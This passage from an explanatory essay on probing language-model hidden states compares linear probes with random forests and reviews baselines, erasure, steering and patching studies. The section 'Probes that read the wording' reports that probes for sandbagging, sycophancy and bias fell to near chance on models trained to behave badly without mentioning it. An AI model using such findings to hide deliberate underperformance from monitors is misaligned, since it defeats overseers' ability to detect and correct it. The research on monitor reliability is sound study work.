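| Two thresholds on the sum of all coordinates | 97% |

The linear probe beats the forest by about 21 points, even though the code isn't linear. Both probes get nearly all of the double-strength nouns wrong, the forest because it can hardly detect the mark. A small neural network could learn the third rule, so its result would be much better evidence than the forest's about whether the code is linear.

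Li and Subramani's neural network did no better than their linear probe on inflection, which is evidence against a nonlinear pattern that the linear probe missed. Without the neural network, the forest's low score would not have ruled out such a pattern.

When a linear probe and a random forest are equally accurate, both may be close to the highest accuracy that the labels allow, in which case the task is too easy to show the difference between them. They may also be right about different examples. If both are 90% accurate but make different mistakes, averaging their predictions should give higher accuracy than either probe alone, and each probe is using information that the other misses.

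On a small test set, two probes can appear tied, or one can appear better, by chance. Suppose that, out of 200 test nouns, only the linear probe is right on 12 and only the forest is right on 6. The linear probe's accuracy is then 3 percentage points higher. If the probes were equally good, a split at least this uneven among those 18 nouns would still happen about 24% of the time. Hazenoot and colleagues used this kind of paired test, called McNemar's test, to compare their methods.

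### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both probes need the same training, validation and test rows. If one is cross-validated and the other uses a single split, they train on different amounts of data. The comparison also depends on which new examples are in the test set, because the boosted trees beat logistic regression on familiar text but lost on some of the unfamiliar text.

A reasonable way to tune both probes with equal effort is to try the same number of settings for each, say 20, and choose among them on the validation rows. Giving both probes identical settings doesn't achieve this, as the shared learning rate in the prompt-injection study illustrates. For the linear probe, the researcher would vary the type and strength of the penalty. For the forest, the important settings are the number of coordinates per split, the minimum leaf size and the number of coordinates that feature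 selection keeps. Each probe should also be allowed its own layer, chosen on the validation rows.

**Coordinates available.** Researchers often give a forest 100 selected coordinates and a linear probe all 4,096. Two things then differ at once, the probe and its input. Training both probes on both inputs separates them:

| | 100 selected coordinates | All 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | shows the cost of selection | the usual linear result |
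| Random forest | the usual forest result | shows whether selection helped the forest |

If the linear probe's performance drops to the forest's level when it is given only the selected coordinates, feature selection caused the forest's lower performance. If the linear probe still does much better, those coordinates contain information that the forest uses poorly. Both probes should also be given the same summaries, if any are used, because a forest trained on logit-lens statistics and a linear probe trained on raw hidden states have different inputs.

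As a control task, both probes should also learn the same random labels for the same words, with feature selection repeated for those labels. If the forest scores 92% on real labels and 85% on random ones, while the linear probe scores 90% and 60%, the forest's 2-point lead on real labels could easily come from memorising nouns. If the forest keeps its lead on nouns missing from the training data, memorising can't explain it.

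## What high accuracy leaves open whichever probe is used

Even a probe that makes no errors may be detecting something other than the concept, such as a difference in topic or wording between the labelled groups. Its accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. A fair comparison of two probes can show which one predicts the labels better, but it can't resolve either of these questions.

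### A perfect score on reasoning types

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether the open model Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning separately. They took 250 questions each from the benchmarks LogiQA 2.0 (deduction), ARC-Challenge (induction) and αNLI (abduction, or choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

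Each reasoning type came from its own benchmark, so "deductive" and "from LogiQA" label the same questions. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also scored 100%. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary, subject and layout, and αNLI has two answer choices per question while the others have four. The number of choices can't fully explain the accuracy, because a probe still separated the two four-choice benchmarks almost perfectly.

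In their main control, Sahoo and colleagues removed format from the hidden states. They used a regression to predict each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of answers and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction and retrained the probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%), and they conclude that format explains the entire separation.

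This test could hardly have come out differently, because benchmark and reasoning type are the same variable here. The regression therefore predicts the average hidden state for each reasoning type. Subtracting that prediction leaves all three types with nearly the same average, so a linear probe can no longer separate them. Subtracting the average plural state from plural nouns and the average singular state from singular ones would also make a linear probe for grammatical number fail in Llama, even though Llama uses grammatical number. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal. They leave for future work a milder version that would remove only the number of answers and the response length.

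Their other two tests are weak. The first compared the model's written reasoning with a short description of each type, which is a crude measure of how a model reasons. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases. The second pushed hidden states from one type's average towards another's on at most 15 questions that the model had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% for random pushes of the same size. Five of 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives $p=(5+1)/(20+1)=0.286$. With so few questions, the test could easily miss a real effect.

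The 100% score is therefore no evidence that Qwen separates types of reasoning, but the controls don't show that it fails to. Testing that would take data in which reasoning type and format vary independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used a dataset of this kind, crossing two kinds of context with two kinds of format, to study whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. The linear probes responded overwhelmingly to benchmark format and failed to generalise across free-form prompts.

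### Probes that read the wording

Probes that monitor models for bad behaviour can have the same problem. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studied probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. The text often reveals the behaviour, because the instructions ask for it or the model's written reasoning mentions it. Removing this text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

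The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without ever mentioning it. On these models the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 (practically chance) for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. This is good evidence that the probes had relied on the text, but weaker evidence about what the models encode, since a probe trained without the telltale text might have found some other sign of sandbagging.

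*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. The probes then did much worse than chance, ranking harmless requests above malicious ones in more than 90% of pairs. Removing the words seems to have reversed the cue instead of eliminating it, so the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much the probes depended on those words.

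### Five kinds of probe on learners' essays

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained five kinds of probe on seven models that turn texts into vectors, to predict how well language learners write. They used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine collections, or corpora, graded on the European scale from A1 to C2. They scored the probes with the quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the grades and about 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

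They tested each probe on held-out essays from the same corpora, then trained it again with one corpus missing and tested it on that corpus. The baseline used boosted trees on essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The table gives scores at the best layer of two of the models:

| Probe | Qwen3-8B, same corpora | Qwen3-8B, new corpus | E5-Large, same corpora | E5-Large, new corpus |
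|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.677 | 0.377 | 0.640 | 0.520 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.692 | 0.458 | 0.636 | 0.515 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.447 | 0.581 | 0.433 |
| Neural network, predicting a number | 0.726 | 0.512 | 0.694 | 0.487 |
| Neural network, predicting a class | 0.740 | 0.473 | 0.696 | 0.451 |
| Baseline, no model | 0.446 | 0.336 | 0.446 | 0.336 |

Every probe did worse on a new corpus. A neural network transferred best on Qwen3-8B and plain linear regression on E5-Large, so neither kind of probe consistently transferred better. Averaged over all models, layers and probes, the score fell from 0.587 to 0.379, and the lead over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

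This is probably because the corpora contain different mixes of grades. In the Italian corpus, 96% of essays are graded A2 or B1, while in one of the English corpora, 76% are graded B2 or above. A probe that detected only which corpus an essay came from could therefore predict its grade well, but this would be useless on a corpus the probe wasn't trained on.

Part of the fall has other causes. The baseline also got worse, which suggests that the corpora apply the scale differently. The first test also pools all nine corpora, so a probe can raise its score just by telling Italian essays from English ones, while the second test measures only distinctions within one corpus. The probes probably learned something about proficiency, but much less than the first scores suggest.

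### Text-only baselines

The most direct check for such shortcuts is a classifier trained on the text alone. A common choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give more weight to rare ones. The relevant measure is then the probe's margin over this baseline rather than over chance.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to recognise ten emotions. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models for whether a user's request would require outside information, further processing, or an action that changes something. They counted a prediction as correct only if all three answers were right. They also wrote misleading requests, such as one that quotes a report titled "Current Stock" and asks for a number already given in the request.

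| Accuracy | Best text-only classifier | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ten emotions | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Requirements of a request, Llama-3.1 8B | 86.0% | 94.0% |
| The same, with misleading wording | 38.6% | 60.5% |

Chance accuracy on the emotions is 10%, so the probe is 54 points above chance but only 9 points above the method that uses the words alone. The misleading requests are more informative because, although both methods did worse on them, the probe's lead grew from 8 points to 22, which simple word cues can't easily explain.

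The advantage of probing hidden states over classifying the text alone varies a good deal between concepts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment from hidden states and 0.83 from TF-IDF, which can't handle phrases like "not bad". *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for the steps in models' written reasoning, and its probes beat text-only classifiers overall. The main exception was breaking a problem into parts, a step that models introduce with stock phrases.

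*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports every result as a margin over the strongest of four baselines built from the question alone. One task was predicting, before a model answers, whether it will decline a question or give a confident wrong answer. The probe's margin was 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 on Qwen3-1.7B. On Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2, no more than the variation between cross-validation rounds. Small margins need particular caution because the probe's layer was chosen from 29 and the baseline from only four versions. Kazei points out that this difference alone would make the average margin slightly positive even if the hidden states added nothing.

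A text-only baseline controls only for the features it includes. A probe that beats a baseline of word counts could be using word order, which is still a property of the text. If the probe and the baseline are equally accurate, the model may still represent the concept, because the words and the hidden states can carry the same information.

### Removing a nuisance variable and changing the data

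When a researcher can name and measure the suspected shortcut, another option is to subtract its effect from the hidden states. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, probed Qwen3-4B for whether the program it was about to write would pass its tests. Longer problems tend to be harder, so the probe might only have been reading length. For each coordinate $h_j$, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to the prompt length $z$ on the training rows and kept the remainder:

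$$h_j'=h_j-(a_j+b_jz)$$

The AUROC was 0.881 before the subtraction and 0.842 after it, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. Unlike the benchmark labels in the Qwen3-14B study, prompt length only partly overlaps with the concept, so the probe could have passed or failed this test. Length explains little of the probe's success, but other features that make a problem look difficult could still explain a lot of it.

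This subtraction works less well for a random forest because it removes only the linear effect of length. Suppose a coordinate varies more in long prompts than in short ones. After the subtraction, its average no longer depends on length, but its spread still does, and a forest can detect that with two thresholds. Before relying on the result, the researcher should train a forest to predict length from the adjusted hidden states and check that it fails.

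A correlation can mislead even if it exists only in the probing data. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images that showed no microscope lens, then added a lens to some of the melanoma images used for probing. Linear probes assigned more importance to the lens as its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The classifier can't have learned to rely on the lens, but a probe could predict it from the melanoma information in the hidden state. The paper's own method, which divides the variance in a layer among all the concepts together, attributed less than 1% to the lens.

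The main advantage of testing on new datasets is that researchers don't have to list in advance the shortcuts the probe might use. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 points on new datasets. However, a new dataset can contain the same shortcut as the old one, so a probe that relies on it can still do well. The new dataset can also use a different definition of the concept, as may have happened with the essay corpora.

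### Information that the model never needed

Even if a probe reads exactly the right concept, the model may not use that concept. The classic demonstration is by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They did the same with pairs restricted to singular subjects and pairs restricted to singular objects.

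They then probed the networks' sentence vectors with a small neural network, on sentences of both kinds. For one type of network the accuracies were:

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Chance accuracy is 50%. The probe recovered each property about equally well whether or not the property could have been useful. It can't have done this by memorising words, because its training data didn't contain the relevant words from the test sentences.

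Much of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When the networks started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, still above chance and nearly equal. In a final test, Ravichander and colleagues used made-up strings and a task that depended only on the first letter of each string. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could identify which ones contained it with accuracy well above chance. Narrower networks retained less of this information, which the task did not require.

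The argument also applies to current language models, which are much newer and more complex than these networks. It perhaps applies more strongly to them, since a model with thousands of coordinates has plenty of room for information its task doesn't require.

### Erasing, adding and swapping

One way to test whether a model uses a concept is to erase a direction from its hidden states. If $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the edited state is

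$$h'=h-(\hat w\cdot h)\,\hat w$$

Erasing the probe's direction $\hat w$ changes a state with a value of 3 along it to one with a value of 0 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If the model needs that direction, its behaviour should get worse. *Refit the Probe* adds two precautions. If researchers standardised the coordinates before training the probe, as they often do, they have to divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation to find the right direction to erase. They should also compare the result with erasing random directions along which the hidden states vary about as much, because removing any high-variance direction may do damage. In that study, erasing the probe's direction did more damage than erasing any of the 200 random directions chosen this way.

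Erasing one direction doesn't necessarily erase the concept. A newly trained probe can often still find it in the remaining activations, so an unchanged output may only mean that the model still encodes the concept in other directions. The output may also stay the same because, according to *Many Are My Names* (2026), the same information is available at several tokens, and the model can compute at one position what the researcher removed at another.

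Steering, which adds a direction to the hidden state, avoids this problem. The edited state is $h'=h+\alpha d$, where $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the size of the push. If pushing towards "plural" makes the model write "are" after a singular noun, that direction can influence the verb. A failure is harder to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe distinguished true statements from false ones with perfect accuracy, but small pushes along the probe's direction had no consistent effect on how often the model answered truthfully. The largest of these pushes was under 9% of the typical length of a hidden state and may have been too weak.

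Success doesn't identify a unique direction either. Kazei found three directions for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, and pushing the hidden state along any of them turned most of the model's confident wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of these openings became complete refusals. Making the model start with the same words, without changing the hidden state, produced complete refusals at the same rate. The directions therefore seem to control how the reply begins.

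The third method, activation patching, swaps hidden states between two runs. A researcher could run Llama on "The one deer in the park" and "The two deer in the park", copy the layer-16 state at "deer" from the second run into the first, and see whether the next word changes from "is" to "are". This needs no probe at all, but it copies everything else in that state along with grammatical number. To limit the swap to one direction, the researcher copies only the value along it:

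$$h_A'=h_A+(\hat w\cdot h_B-\hat w\cdot h_A)\,\hat w$$

### Why a forest gives no direction

A linear probe supplies a direction for all of these edits except the full swap. The gradient of its score, $w\cdot h+b$, is $w$ at every hidden state. A neural-network probe also has a gradient, though it differs from one state to the next. This gradient was enough to edit the board in Othello-GPT.

A forest's score is constant within each of its boxes, so its gradient is zero there and undefined at the edges. Instead of following the gradient, a researcher could search for the smallest change that alters the forest's vote, but that change may have little effect on the model. Suppose 30 of 50 trees classify a noun as plural, six of them because coordinate 812 is barely above their thresholds. Lowering that coordinate by 0.02 could leave only 24 votes for "plural" and reverse the prediction, but it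 would barely affect Llama's output, which varies smoothly with small changes.

Feature importance doesn't supply a direction either, because it doesn't indicate whether raising or lowering a coordinate makes "plural" more likely. A researcher with only a forest can still swap whole hidden states at the layers where the forest scores well, or use the difference between the average plural and average singular hidden states as a direction. After removing a linear direction, the researcher can also test whether the forest still predicts the concept from the edited states.

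A linear probe's direction is only a candidate for the direction that encodes the concept, because the probe's weights also compensate for overlapping features and for noise that coordinates share. Suppose that, on average, plural nouns differ from singular ones by 1 in the first of two coordinates and not at all in the second, and the noise in the two has a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are proportional to $(1,-0.9)$, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first. These weights point 42 degrees away from the difference in averages. Steering along them would also lower the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with grammatical number. In Kazei's experiment, the angle between the probe's weights and the difference in averages was 63 degrees.

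A probe's direction can also mix features the model uses with features it doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a probe that predicts whether a statement is true into features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model reversed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe reversed the answer for 6% of statements, and removing random features reversed it for 1%.

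### Steering where decoding fails

A model may hold information it doesn't use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether people can also steer a model with information no probe can find. It covered 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf subtracted the average hidden state for prompts without worked examples from the average for prompts with them. Adding this difference to the hidden state for a new prompt without examples often made the model do the task.

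The first readout, the logit lens, counted as successful if it ranked the correct token in the top ten for more than 10% of examples. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked but the logit lens failed at every layer. The reverse happened in only three.

Nadaf then trained a neural-network probe with 1,024 hidden units and tested it on words that were missing from its training data. A second copy learned shuffled answers as a control task. The probe recovered the answers in five of the ten cases. In the three clearest ones that also had strong steering, the results were:

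| Model and task | Steering | Logit lens | Neural-network probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct, first letter | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% | 57 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B, capital | 88.0% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 27 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, first letter | 96.0% | 4.7% | 49.3% | 18 points |

In these cases the hidden states contained the information in a form that the logit lens could not decode. This does not prove that the encoding was nonlinear, because Nadaf did not train an ordinary linear probe for comparison.

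The control task mattered most for naming the colour of an object. In all six models, the probe had the right colour among its top ten answers 82% to 88% of the time, but it scored 88% to 99% with shuffled answers. There are so few common colours that a probe can score well by listing ten of them, whatever the object. The control measured how well a probe can do by guessing frequent answers, much as the majority-class rate does for ordinary accuracy. It could not measure memorisation because the test words were new.

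In the remaining five cases, steering worked, with accuracies from 46% to 90%, but every decoder failed. Nadaf concludes that some of the information is absent from the hidden states. The evidence for this is thin, because three of the five cases are the colour task, where guessing scores so highly that the test could not have detected the information if it were there. Another case is naming synonyms in Mistral. The list had 88 words, a fifth of them held out, and a probe can't learn to produce a synonym that never appears among its training answers.

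The decoders also read hidden states from prompts without steering, whereas the successes came from prompts with steering. Steering may have made the model compute an answer it would not otherwise have computed. In Mistral Instruct, steering raised the logit lens's score on colours from 1.2% to 91.8%.

In Llama, steering hardly changed the logit lens score, probably because the two were scored differently. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the logit lens score counted only the very next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so its score would have included any answer that came first. For capitals, that score stayed below 8% even after steering, so the expected token probably did not come first in most cases.

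A failed probe shows that one kind of classifier, trained on a certain amount of data, could not detect the concept at one place in the model. It doesn't show that the information is absent, or that the model can't be steered towards the concept. The failure is more informative if the same probe can detect a signal of known strength. To test this, a researcher can add a vector of known length, in a random direction, to half of the hidden states and train the probe to identify which states were changed. If a linear probe detects the change but a forest doesn't, the forest's failure on a real concept is very weak evidence about the model.
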